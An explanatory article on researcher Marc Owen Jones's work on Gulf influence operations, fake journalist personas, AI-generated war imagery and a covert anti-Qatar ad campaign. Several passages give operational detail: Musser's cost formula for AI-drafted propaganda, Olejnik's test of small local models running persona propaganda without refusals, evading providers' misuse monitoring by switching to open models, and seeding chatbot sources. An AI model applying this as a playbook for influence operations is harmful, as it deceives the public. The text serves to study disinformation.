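# Marc Owen Jones on Generative AI and the Future of Disinformation

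## Who Marc Owen Jones is and how he understands online deception

Marc Owen Jones teaches media analytics at Northwestern University in Qatar, where he is an associate professor. He studies propaganda, online harassment and covert political campaigns in and around the Middle East. Since generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide use, reporters have often asked him how it will affect disinformation. His answers draw on earlier work, from when faking a person online usually took a stolen photograph and some time.

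Jones grew up between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, according to Northwestern University in Qatar, and received his doctorate from Durham University in 2016. After posts at Tübingen and Exeter, he taught at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Doha from 2018 to 2024, and much of the coverage of his work still lists him there. His first book was about political repression in Bahrain, and his work on the country drew retaliation. *Lessons from the Digital Coalface in the Post-Truth Age* (Jones, 2025), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, recounts death threats, impersonators, and caricatures of him as an Iranian puppet. In 2012, Bahrain banned him from returning after he criticised the government on social media.

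### Terms

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is the same kind of material spread without that intent, and the University of Melbourne's *Why is misinformation so powerful?* makes the same distinction. The distinction is hard to apply because investigators almost never see intent. They infer it from signs of organisation among accounts, such as a batch of profiles that all appeared in the same month with photos taken from other people.

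That is why many of the terms here concern who is speaking more than whether the words are true. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort, often by or for a state, to shape what a public believes or talks about. A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, while a troll is usually a person who posts to harass or derail. A synthetic persona is an invented person presented online as real, often with an AI-made face or AI-written posts. A pseudo-news site imitates a news outlet without working as one. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio that show a person or event falsely but realistically.

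### Gulf bots and the 2022 book

Jones became interested in online deception while studying sectarian hate speech on Twitter, when he traced thousands of anti-Shia tweets in his sample to bots belonging to a Saudi television channel. Casual readers and scholars counting hateful tweets would both have mistaken them for public feeling. When Jones reported the bots to Twitter in 2016, the company thanked him and deleted the accounts for “spam-like” behaviour, but it never acknowledged that they were automated.

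The next year Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar. For months afterwards, Jones found, bots and trolls wrote most of the tweets that contained the word "Qatar". Middle East Eye's *Digital authoritarianism*, a review of his second book, notes that a hashtag calling Qatar the bankroller of terror was trending several days before the news story that set off the crisis, which Doha says hackers planted. The review also repeats Jones's estimate that up to 91 percent of the Twitter accounts sharing posts by the Emirati leader Mohammed bin Zayed were fake. That figure is an upper limit from his own analysis, and spotting bots always involves some guesswork about which accounts merely look automated.

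Hurst published the book, *Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jones uses "digital authoritarianism" to mean authoritarian regimes' use of digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. He focuses mostly on manipulation. The book examines how Gulf rulers use disinformation to intimidate their opponents abroad, which is how Ozturk (2024) reads it in *How Do Autocrats Campaign Online?*, but its argument is broader and also covers companies at length.

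In Jones's account, Saudi Arabia and the UAE took on a series of large political projects in the 2010s: a harder line on Iran alongside the first Trump administration, the isolation of Qatar, and the consolidation of power around two ambitious princes, Mohammed bin Salman and Mohammed bin Zayed. Projects on that scale need persuasion campaigns. In Jadaliyya's *Marc Owen Jones, Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, an interview about the book, Jones calls both states “deception superpowers”. He defines such a state as one that has the technology and the will to run influence operations domestically, regionally and internationally, and that sustains them and keeps changing them.

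Much of the capability comes from outside public relations firms, many of them in Western democracies, that sell campaigns to rich clients. Jones calls these arrangements "deception supply chains". In his best-known example, the British firm Bell Pottinger used fake social media accounts to stir up racial tension in South Africa. Its clients were the Guptas, a rich business family who hoped the campaign would distract the public from their corruption.

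"Liberation technology" was the hopeful phrase of the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011, when many people expected Facebook and Twitter to bring democracy. Jones's critical alternative is "neoliberation technology". In his account, technology companies want to know as much as possible about their users because they sell that knowledge to advertisers, while autocrats want the same knowledge to control people. Neither wants barriers to the product's spread, so a company can be useful to a ruler even if it is indifferent to him. In *Tech fuelled Arab Spring, then helped quash it*, Jones makes the more general point that technology is rarely good or bad in itself, and that the outcome depends on what it can do combined with the conditions in which people use it.

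Jones has worked in Qatar since 2018, and the two governments he writes about most led the blockade of Qatar, which raises the question of whether his position influences his choice of targets. *How digital authoritarianism has permeated the Middle East*, an extract from the book's introduction, doesn't address his position, but it does defend the choice. He argues that researchers should start from the known sources of disinformation and not invent a false parity between states that differ greatly in size and appetite for it. Twitter's data gives him some support. When he collated the lists of state-backed accounts that Twitter published for a while, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Bahrain had the most suspended accounts. But he notes that the lists left out operations by democracies such as the United States, whose military has run them. The tally is therefore decent evidence against the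 states on it, but it can't clear states that are missing, including Qatar.

AI is a small part of the book. One chapter is titled "Automating Deceit: Authoritarian AI and Journoganda", and Middle East Eye quotes a warning that, with few ethical safeguards to stop them, "regimes and rulers can project deception to massive audiences". In September 2022, the host of *Real News, Fake News, and No News*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, asked Jones where political communication would go after social media. He talked about surveillance and data profiles, but didn't mention machine-written text or synthetic video. Although he had already named the danger of AI by then, he evidently didn't think of it first.

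### The invented journalists

Jones first encountered a fake reporter in 2011, and no AI was involved. Liliane Khalil, who had thousands of Twitter followers, claimed to have interviewed the king of Bahrain and to be opening an Atlanta bureau for a Bahraini news site. Jones, who tells the story in the preface to the 2022 book, began by making phone calls. The hotel where she had supposedly attended a gala had no record of the event, and the British consulate said that the women in her photograph did not work there. He also found plagiarised articles, and the same pictures of her under several other names. Broadcasters then offered her interviews on condition that she appear on camera. She agreed several times but always pulled out.

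The 2020 case used the same trick on a much larger scale. The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* identified at least 19 invented writers who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications in about a year. The first, “Lin Nguyen”, began publishing in July 2019 as a supposed analyst of South Asian security. Early pieces dealt mostly with East Asia, particularly Hong Kong's economy. In February 2020 someone registered two pseudo-news sites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, on the same day. Most of the personas wrote for these sites, which gave them published work to point to. Twitter accounts followed in March and April, along with LinkedIn pages listing false degrees and jobs.

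They then pitched articles to real editors, and the Washington Examiner, Newsmax, The National Interest, The Jerusalem Post, Al Arabiya and the South China Morning Post published their work. The articles praised the UAE and urged a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Later ones attacked Facebook for appointing Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni Nobel laureate whom Gulf media disliked, to its oversight board. The writers' own Twitter accounts never had more than a few dozen followers, so any audience they had came from the outlets and from people who shared the articles, including a French senator.

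Most of the faces belonged to real people. “Raphael Badani”, the network's most prominent persona, used photographs of Barry Dadon, a San Diego businessman, which the operators took from his blog and his wife's Facebook page. They flipped and cropped stolen pictures so that a reverse image search would miss the originals. For a handful of personas they seem to have used AI-generated portraits, which have no originals to find. The Daily Beast's evidence for this is good for one face and weaker for the others. “Joseph Labba” had an ear without creases and three teeth where there should have been four, and a dentist confirmed to the paper that the mouth looked wrong. The evidence for two other personas was that their eyes, eyebrows and mouths lined up almost perfectly when one face was laid over the other.

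One outlet, International Policy Digest, had an early hint of a problem. In September 2019 it took down an article about Qatar's use of disinformation after complaints about the article's sourcing, but by November it was publishing another member of the network.

The investigation began when Jones noticed suspicious posts by some of the personas. A thread reproduced in Daily Kos' *Whose deepfake personas are these and how many more are out there* credits him as the first to see something wrong with “Nguyen” and “Badani”. He describes what followed as a joint investigation with Adam Rawnsley for The Daily Beast. The reporting found no match for claimed degrees in university records. It also showed that the two websites shared a Google Analytics account, an internet address and a set of encryption certificates, which is hard to explain unless one operator ran both.

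The story ran on Monday 6 July 2020, and Boing Boing (2020) was among the sites that covered it the next day. Twitter suspended 16 accounts. The Daily Beast's *Conservative Sites Pull Articles, Twitter Suspends Accounts After Daily Beast Investigation* reported that both pseudo-news sites were gone by Tuesday. Several outlets deleted the articles without telling their readers. The Forward's *Conservative outlets duped into publishing fake Middle East ‘hot takes’* reported that one editor, at the Jewish News Syndicate, was still looking into the six pieces he had run.

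Nobody has established who ran the network. Twitter promised to disclose any state backing it could prove, but cited only manipulation and spam when it suspended accounts. The articles favoured the UAE, which suggests who benefited but doesn't show who commissioned them. Five years later Jones thought a PR firm working for a government was the most likely culprit, but said he and Rawnsley never found out.

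I think the evidence shows that AI did not matter very much, since most of the personas used stolen photographs and editors still published them. The generated faces saved the operators some of the work of stealing and cropping photographs. People still had to invent the careers, build the websites and win over the editors, and nothing in the reporting suggests that software wrote the articles. One persona was a man in some author biographies and a woman in others, which suggests careless manual work. The generated faces were still new, however. *Fake Journalists Are the Latest Disinformation Twist* (2020), a War College podcast episode recorded a week after the story broke, features Jones discussing the story and covers a website that generates images of people who don't exist.

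Jones says the network succeeded because editors never interviewed its writers by video. A single video call would have shown that the writer was not the person in the picture, just as Liliane Khalil could not appear on camera nine years before. In the 2025 essay he adds that AI can now generate convincing video clones, so the check he would have recommended in 2020 is no longer conclusive.

### Dysinfluence

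After the exposure, Human Events, an American conservative outlet, reviewed the article it had published under a false name, found no factual errors, and kept it up, adopting the argument as its own. That defence is hard to answer if disinformation just means false statements, because the article may well have contained none. But the author was fake, and so was the impression that many independent analysts had looked at Qatar and come to the same view.

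Jones now has a word that fits such cases, "dysinfluence", which he explains in his Substack newsletter, *Dysinfluence*. The term combines "dys", which he glosses as harmful, with "influence", and refers to the strategic exploitation of influence systems to shape what people believe and also "how they come to believe it". Somebody studying dysinfluence would ask how a claim reached the reader and why it looked credible, whereas a fact-checker asks whether it is true. They would count an invented byline or a bought crowd as the harm even if every sentence were accurate. On the Gulf hashtags, for example, a thousand bots could express an opinion about Qatar without stating a falsehood and still mislead anyone who took them for a thousand people.

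Jones's short definition of dysinfluence has no test for when exploiting influence systems becomes harmful, which is a weakness because lobbyists and advertisers exploit them too. False identity settles the question in the 2020 case, but a paid commentator writing under her own name would be harder to classify. The definition also assumes a strategist, unlike “blind epistemic power”, Jones's phrase for machine-made content that floods public knowledge without aiming to inform. Jones and Dsouza (2026) also published *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”*, their study of a covert anti-Muslim advertising campaign, under the name Dysinfluence.

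### Main statements on AI

Leaving aside short remarks to reporters, these are the principal ones:

- July 2020: *Fake Journalists Are the Latest Disinformation Twist*, interview with War College
- July 2020: *Artificial Journalists*, interview with the podcast *Government vs. the Robots*
- July 2022: *Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, chapter 4
- 2023 and 2024: op-eds for Al Jazeera and The New Arab on AI in the Gaza war
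- Spring 2025: *Lessons from the Digital Coalface in the Post-Truth Age*, in *Daedalus*
- 29 October 2026: *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”*, with Sohan Dsouza

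## How generative AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce

Jones's main claim about AI, made in DAWN's *Information Warfare in the Israel/U.S.-Iran War*, is that it "lowers the cost of producing convincing visual narratives", both for networks linked to states and for opportunists. DAWN, an advocacy group where Jones is a non-resident fellow, interviewed him early in the war that began in February 2026.

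The claim that generative AI makes propaganda cheaper has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. A single fake may cost less to make. People may make more fakes, or make them sooner after an event, while reliable news is still scarce. Someone who could never have faked a missile strike may now be able to do it at home. Jones seems to believe all of this. He says AI makes it easier to flood the information space and rapidly shape perceptions of the Iran war. Ward's *Misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, a Euronews article, quotes him as saying that deepfake technology is now "accessible to anyone with a smartphone". But he gives no cost figures, so his examples of what people made are weak evidence of how much they saved.

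### Fabricated images of the Iran war

Jones's examples include an AI-generated picture of a huge explosion at an Iraqi airport, satellite images altered to suggest damage to a US Navy base, and fake accounts impersonating senior Iranian clerics. Other posts showed burning buildings in Gulf cities and damaged American ships. Jones notes that some of this needed no AI, because people also reposted old clips and put false captions on real footage. Reposting an old clip was already free, so AI saves the most work when no suitable clip exists, for example when a propagandist wants to show specific damage to a specific base.

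The altered satellite picture is the best documented case. Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted before-and-after images that it said showed "completely destroyed" American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. According to *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, in the newspaper Dawn, the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. In AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, fact-checkers noticed buildings in the second image that were missing from the first, and Google's detection tool found a watermark from Google's own AI. The picture exaggerated real damage. Two ballistic missiles had struck the Qatari base, Al Jazeera reported, and genuine satellite pictures showed damage at the Bahraini one, including to the white dome that appears in the fake.

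Jones names several motives for such images. Some exaggerate military success, and others spread fear of further escalation. He told Ward that images inflating Iran's successes arguably add to the pressure on Gulf states to push for de-escalation. Other posters just want money from clicks. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* explains that revenue-sharing programmes, including the one on X, pay users according to how many impressions their posts get. An image of a burning skyscraper can therefore earn money for someone who has no view on the war.

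These motives are hard to tell apart from the picture alone. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* reports that accounts associated with the Iranian government shared an AI-generated video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain, which is decent evidence of a state motive in that case. The analytics firm Cyabra, cited by The Decoder, found that most of the war's AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda, but an account can favour Iran without working for it. When DAWN asked Jones whether he had identified any organised operation, he answered "Not yet". At that point, his claim about state-linked networks rested more on experience of earlier conflicts than on a network he had documented in this one.

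The evidence on volume and speed is better. New York Times reporters found more than 110 different AI fakes in the first two weeks of the war, with a combined audience of millions, according to The Decoder. On 4 March, days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said it might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Neither source gives a comparable count for an earlier war, so the record is an experienced observer's impression. EDMO's *The first AI war* had already given that name to an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran, in which Tehran Times also posted one of the first viral fakes.

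Some of the war's propaganda did not need to be believed, because viewers could enjoy it while knowing it was made up. Jones told Ward that the American side used videos intercut with Hollywood clips to appeal to a "far-right aesthetic that rejects empathy in favour of humiliation". Iran often answered with memes mocking the United States, alongside images that exaggerated its own military successes.

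### Emirati influencers and a false Greene

Jones has himself investigated a case involving AI-written text. *The rise of the Emirati dis-influencers*, published in Middle East Eye, describes a group of young Emirati commentators who present themselves as independent moderates but whose views closely follow the UAE's foreign policy. Jones uses "dis-influencers" for people with reach who repeatedly spread disinformation or propaganda. Most of the group were almost unknown until late 2024. At least seven of their X accounts date from that December, and five news-like websites, including The Washington Eye and Daily Euro Times, were registered within weeks of each other in October and November. Members film in what looks like the same studio, with the same black-and-silver globe. They blame the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, for everything from Sudan's civil war to environmental damage.

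The websites publish large numbers of low-quality articles by freelance writers, often with AI's help, and occasionally an "exclusive". In May 2025 The Washington Eye reported that Libya's prime minister had transferred $400 million to Turkey, and implicated the Brotherhood. The authors appear to be fictional. Libyan media denied the story and the site quietly removed it, but it stayed up on X and kept circulating. In Jones's account, AI helped to fill the rest of the site so that the story appeared in something resembling a newspaper, but he doesn't say that AI wrote the story itself.

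In the summer of 2025, a single publisher also released books under the names of eight or more of the commentators within three months. Jones thinks AI generated the texts, since they have formulaic structures, too many em dashes and almost no bibliographies. These signs are weak, because many people write formulaically and a missing bibliography could just mean haste. The timing is stronger evidence, though a team of ghostwriters could also explain it. He argues that the books are meant to make the commentators look like authorities, because search engines and AI systems register them as published authors.

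This network has real people who speak at Cambridge and Georgetown, whereas the people behind the invented journalists of 2020 had nobody to put on camera. The network uses AI for some of its speakers' supporting credentials, which lowers only part of the operation's costs. Trips across three continents, filming and paid promotion still cost money, and Jones says it remains unclear who pays.

Jones also wrote in his newsletter about an AI-generated impostor of the American politician Marjorie Taylor Greene. It set off a viral rumour that the United States, Britain, Israel, the UAE and 17 other countries (19 in some versions) were about to recognise Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991. Impersonating a well-known politician takes less work than inventing a persona, because the politician already has a biography and an audience.

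### The price of a post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to put numbers on the saving for short social media posts. When people write everything, a post costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour. With AI, the same person reads machine-written drafts and throws away the bad ones. The cost then depends on how quickly she can review drafts and how many of them are any good:

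cost per usable post = (w ÷ (a × L) + c) ÷ p

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and a is how many times faster reviewing is than writing. Generating one draft costs c, and p is the share of drafts the operator can use. AI is worth using when the result is less than w ÷ L, the cost of a human-written post.

Musser took the wages and output mostly from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll operations. The middle of each range gives a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, reviewing six times faster than writing, and about one cent per draft. Reviewing a draft then costs about 6.1 cents in labour, or 7.1 cents with the computing included. Dividing by the usable share gives the following:

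| How the operator makes the post | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes it | 36.5 cents |
| AI drafts, one in four usable | 28.3 cents |
| AI drafts, three in four usable | 9.4 cents |

With these midpoints, using AI breaks even when about 19 percent of drafts are usable. Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values from the full ranges, and the average break-even point was 25 percent, which is still low. For a campaign of ten million posts with three in four drafts usable, the average saving was $3 million, with a 95 percent interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

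Three million dollars isn't much to a Gulf state, and AI would have saved nothing on many of the posts that Twitter attributed to Saudi Arabia and Egypt, because those were automated quotations from the Quran. The formula is more interesting for small operators if we count hours. At the same midpoints, 10,000 posts take about 670 hours to write by hand and about 150 hours with a model if three-quarters of its drafts are usable. That is roughly a month's work for one person instead of four, which supports Jones's point about opportunists better than the dollar figures do.

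But the model covers only part of what Jones is talking about. Musser leaves out the costs of advertising and of maintaining fake accounts, and the accounts can cost more than the writing. The estimate of reviewing speed comes from studies of programmers. Musser priced only text, but suggests that the approach could extend to images if some of the quantities were redefined. AI probably saves more on a fake video of a missile strike than on text, since the alternative is a skilled video editor, but that is a guess.

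*Generative propaganda* compares the output of a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. The tools helped the site produce more disinformation, and the breadth of its coverage shifted at around the same time. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. This supports Jones's claim about volume more strongly than any count of wartime fakes, because the study tracks the same producer over time.

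### Taking out the reviewer

In Musser's model, cheaper computing hardly lowers the cost of a post, because most of that cost is the reviewer's wages, but removing the reviewer lowers it greatly. Averaged over the full ranges, a post costs 44 cents by hand and about one cent with full automation. In 2023 Musser expected most operators to keep a human reviewer, except in campaigns of distraction, where the quality of each post is unimportant. AI companies can try to raise propagandists' costs by monitoring for misuse and cutting off their access, but Musser found that this does little once propagandists can switch to an open model of similar quality.

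Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models that run on ordinary hardware could produce propaganda without human involvement. He gave four models eight political personas, ranging from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one condition the models answered the original post, and in the other they argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies, which another small model graded.

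The replies stayed in character, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and none of the models refused. The choice of persona made more difference than the choice of model. Arguing also made the far-left and far-right personas more extreme: depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of their replies counted as extreme when they answered the original post, and 69 to 85 percent when they rebutted someone.

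The grader was a version of one of the models under test. It gave that model the lowest marks for staying in character, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the high scores, but no person checked whether it marked all the models too generously. Olejnik also didn't measure whether the replies would persuade anyone. He concludes that influence operations can now run from end to end on commodity hardware. That goes further than his experiment, which generated and graded short English replies offline and didn't involve keeping an account active on a real platform.

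Olejnik does agree with Jones that individuals can take part. In *AI propaganda factories*, King's College London's plain summary of the work, he includes people operating from home among the possible users. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, including Olejnik, reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of AI agents running influence operations at scale, although the components were improving quickly and becoming easier to get.

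### What propagandists chose to make

Cheap production doesn't determine what people will produce. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate study from the one about the Russia-linked site, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues held 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India who make propaganda or work against it. Both places had national elections in 2024. In Taiwan they interviewed "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including influencers and political consultants.

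Much of what they heard supports Jones on volume and speed. After a mistranslated government alert in Taiwan reported a missile launch instead of a satellite flyover, there was a flurry of "AIPasta", in which AI rewords one message many times so that the posts don't look like copies. AI also saved work on translation, which Musser's formula leaves out. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that were arguing on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States.

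The aim in such cases is often to crowd out other subjects, which Daepp and colleagues call distortion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) similarly report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about.

Deception is where the interviews complicate Jones's account. Defenders in both places had expected AI mostly to produce hidden, hostile fakes of candidates, and they saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sorted what they did find by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

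| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", such as a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech with controversial statements added |

Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described a deliberately cartoonish image of a candidate and said that people who understand the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". Creators also feared the law and losing their reputations. One founder of an AI company began visibly watermarking his work after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress, and a marketer said that he would stop getting work if the industry caught him doing something shady. The creators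 had some reason to sound scrupulous when describing their trade to researchers, though others can see the watermark and the cartoonish style for themselves. Daepp and colleagues didn't interview any creators in Taiwan.

If these creators are right, production costs were not the main thing holding them back. Someone who makes a fake for free can still lose their career or be taken to court. This fits the Iran war quite well, where many of the accounts were anonymous and faced neither risk. Jones's idea of dysinfluence can also include open persuasion, since it doesn't require a false statement. In the DAWN interview, however, he talks mostly about fabricated and mislabelled pictures. His advice there, to run reverse image searches and look for distorted hands, wouldn't help with a cartoon that viewers already recognise as one.

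## How propaganda reaches people and what platforms are responsible for

A handful of companies decide much of what people see on social media. In the DAWN interview, Jones says that platforms are "engineered to make transparency and identification difficult", which makes influence operations hard to trace. He also says that whoever owns "the means of information production", at present the big American technology companies, has a strategic advantage in what can be censored and how algorithms can be manipulated.

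The first claim is partly about intention, and there is little evidence for that part. Santini, Leal and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, once invited outside developers to build on Facebook's map of who knows whom. It then cut back their access to data, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users. The restrictions made research harder, but the earlier openness had harmed users' privacy. Courts can sometimes reverse such restrictions. EU DisinfoLab (2026) reports that a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group, data for its research on the Hungarian elections. The group had sued under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

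Jones's largest investigation is about an advertiser who paid the platforms to reach an audience. He gives no example in the interview of a platform owner biasing an algorithm or censoring one side.

### The Qatar Plot

In July 2024, Jones and Sohan Dsouza, a computational social scientist, published *The Qatar Plot*, a report on a covert campaign against Qatar, Muslims and migrants that ran mostly through Facebook ads. They had spent more than five months documenting the campaign, according to Byline Times (2024). It had a reach of at least 41 million, according to data from Facebook's public ad library. In an AFP story carried by Al-Monitor (2024), they conservatively estimated that the ads had cost up to $270,000.

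Meta told AFP that it had found and removed the network nearly two months earlier and had blocked links to the campaign's websites. It then said the operators had spent $1.2 million on its platforms, more than four times the outside estimate. The two figures may not cover exactly the same ads. Still, the gap is good evidence for Jones's first claim, because two researchers who had studied the campaign for months missed most of the spending. But they could not have measured the campaign's reach at all without Meta's ad library.

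In the thread announcing the 2026 report, Jones (2026) says that after the takedown, advertising returned under new names in November 2024 and at scale in October 2025, by then on YouTube and TikTok as well as Facebook. The takedown may also have been incomplete. Meta dated it to around mid-May 2024, but in a later thread on elections Jones (2026) reports that ads from one of the campaign's French pages, Défendons la laïcité ("Let's defend secularism"), reached 3.7 million people on 13 June.

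### Manufacturing the "Great Replacement"

The second report, published on 29 October 2026, covers 37 months of the same operation across 30 countries. Jones and Dsouza archived its ads and videos as it ran and added data from Ad Clarity, a commercial ad tracker. They found 72 named campaigns on 64 Facebook page identities. The names included "Qonspiracy", "Qatarsis" and "Doha Dirt". Each had its own branding, so one operation looked like dozens of small groups that independently opposed Qatar.

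The campaign's first ads targeted Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Facebook ads across Europe then called on Sheikha Moza, the mother of Qatar's emir, to help free the Israeli hostages in Gaza. Later ads urged boycotts of Qatari investments such as Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain, and then claimed that Qatar was "Islamising" Europe. This claim is a version of the "Great Replacement", the racist conspiracy theory that a hidden elite is deliberately replacing white Europeans with migrants, most of them Muslim. The campaign presented Qatar as the organiser, a role that antisemitic versions of the theory usually assign to the financier George Soros.

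In Lebanon the campaign blamed Iran and the armed movement Hezbollah for the war with Israel. It put up billboards there, many in the name of One Peace Global, an organisation that doesn't exist. In 2026 it also ran at least 118 TikTok ads calling for regime change in Iran, some by 24 February, four days before the American and Israeli strikes began.

Besides running ads, the operation rented billboards in Times Square and staged a protest outside a Valentino shop in Atlanta. At least 24 sockpuppets (accounts that one person or team secretly runs under several names) edited Wikipedia. More than 7,500 people signed a petition from a fake human rights group. Middle East Eye's *Smear campaign targeted Qatar with deepfake videos and ads* adds that the petition's supposed author, "John Anderson", was also fake.

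Jones and Dsouza put the campaign's recorded total at 533 million exposures. That isn't 533 million people, because the total combines three different measures. An impression is one display of an ad, so somebody who sees it five times produces five impressions. Reach is an estimate of how many accounts saw an ad at least once, but the same person can appear in the reach of twenty different ads. A view means that a video played for as long as the platform requires. The main components are:

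| Source | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,473 Facebook ads | Reach | 94.7 million |
| 189 YouTube videos | Views | 132 million |
| 359 TikTok ads | Reach | 72.2 million |
| 105 videos on one TikTok account | Views | 5.6 million |
| Ad Clarity's data on 17 pages | Impressions | 262 million |

The rows add up to more than the 533 million total, presumably because the tracker and the archive cover some of the same ads. The total also depends on all 72 campaigns belonging to one operation. Jones and Dsouza separately project 831 million, which includes an estimate for ads they couldn't obtain from the archives.

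Jones says the campaign appears to be one of the largest influence operations on record by documented reach, ahead of Russia's 2016 activity on Twitter, which had 288 million impressions. He warns that platforms count audiences differently. The most comparable figure for the campaign is the tracker's 262 million impressions, which is slightly lower than Russia's but covers only 17 pages. The claim about money is firmer, since $1.2 million is the most Meta has disclosed for any operation aimed at EU member states.

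### Elections and audiences

Jones also argues that the campaign interfered in elections, and Germany is his strongest example. About two-thirds of the 40.2 million exposures recorded there in 2026 came between late June and 6 September, the day the state of Saxony-Anhalt voted. But the videos he cites from that period were about Berlin, which is a different state.

The French ads are weaker evidence of an attempt to influence an election. Jones counts 37 million exposures between July and the Senate election in late September, and another 18 million in October, so the monthly rate went up after the vote. Local officials and other delegates elect French senators, so ads to the general public would be an odd way to influence the result. In Italy, the last dated ad ended four weeks before the local elections, and most of the TikTok ads there were about Iran. Jones himself says the campaign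 is designed to shape attitudes over time and not only at elections, which fits these dates better.

Nobody knows whether the ads changed any attitudes. For the 2024 report, Jones and Dsouza looked at more than 400 Facebook comments linked to a British ad called "SaveEurope" and found Islamophobia, fatalism about cultural change, and support for the Great Replacement theory. However, people who already held those views were probably the most likely to comment. Britain had the largest recorded audience, with 154 million exposures, but British users were also hearing similar ideas elsewhere, and nobody has separated the effect of the ads from the effect of those other sources. The Nerve's *Revealed* (2026) cites a home secretary who warned of a "hurricane" of migration. It also quotes Sunder Katwala of the think tank British Future, who attributes the recent shift in debate partly to an online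 climate that includes Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

### What AI made and what money bought

The campaign used AI to make images, parody songs and, in Lebanon, videos that sarcastically thanked Iran "for destroying the South". One series of ads promoted an imaginary "Euro Summer Fest" hosted by Qatar. But the operators also recut real footage of migration and protests, and some channels produced multi-part narrated documentaries. The published totals don't separate AI-made material from the rest, so they can't show how much of the audience AI content attracted.

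The cost of reaching people is easier to work out. For the pages it covered, Ad Clarity recorded $1.59 million of spending and 262 million impressions:

$1,590,000 ÷ 262,000,000 × 1,000 ≈ $6.07 per thousand impressions

If AI cut the cost of a parody song from $500 to $5 (prices invented for illustration), an operator who paid about $6,070 to show the song a million times would save less than 8 percent of the total. Cheaper production matters little to someone who plans to spend heavily on showing each ad.

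Production costs matter more when each ad is small. The average Facebook ad in the archive reached about 64,000 accounts, which would cost roughly $390 at the same price per view if each account saw it once. At that scale, making a new ad by hand could easily cost more than showing it, unless the operators reused the same video. AI may therefore have been most useful for producing many short-lived ads under changing names. Someone still had to pay to show the ads, and YAC News' *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026) reports that Jones and Dsouza put the cost of the whole campaign at between $5 million and $11 million.

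AI propaganda can also spread without a budget like that. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the creator of an anti-Muslim Facebook page, who said that everything on it was AI, even the name. Many of its videos had hundreds of thousands of views before Meta removed the accounts. A page like this depends on the platform's algorithm to find an audience, whereas an advertiser can choose which country sees its ads and in which week, as the Qatar campaign did.

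Bots are another way of avoiding the cost of ads. In November 2025 Jones (2025) posted a diagram of what he said were approximately 19,000 bots "whitewashing the atrocities in El Fasher", a city in Sudan's Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had carried out mass killings there after capturing it the month before. Jones says he drew the diagram with "the Z Splitter Algorithm", but his post doesn't explain how he decided which accounts were bots. A network diagram can show that accounts are connected or behave alike without showing that software runs them. The number is therefore much weaker evidence than the advertising data, and it doesn't show how many people read the posts. A month before posting the diagram, Jones had published an investigation of 50 AI-generated accounts posting pro-UAE propaganda about the war in Sudan.

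Jones has also begun to worry about propaganda that reaches people through chatbots. He told Al Jazeera in 2025 that anyone who makes enough noise on social media or highly ranked websites can influence the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. If so, propagandists don't need human followers as long as their material gets into the sources a chatbot draws on.

### Who was behind the ads

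Jones and Dsouza don't know who ordered the campaign, but they have several clues about where its staff worked, which the activist site YAC News summarises. Production files show a Sunday-to-Thursday working week, daytime hours in Israeli summer time, and drives and folders with Hebrew names. A Wikipedia editing session tied to the campaign exposed an Israeli internet address. Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical public relations executive who later chaired the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, twice shared campaign material.

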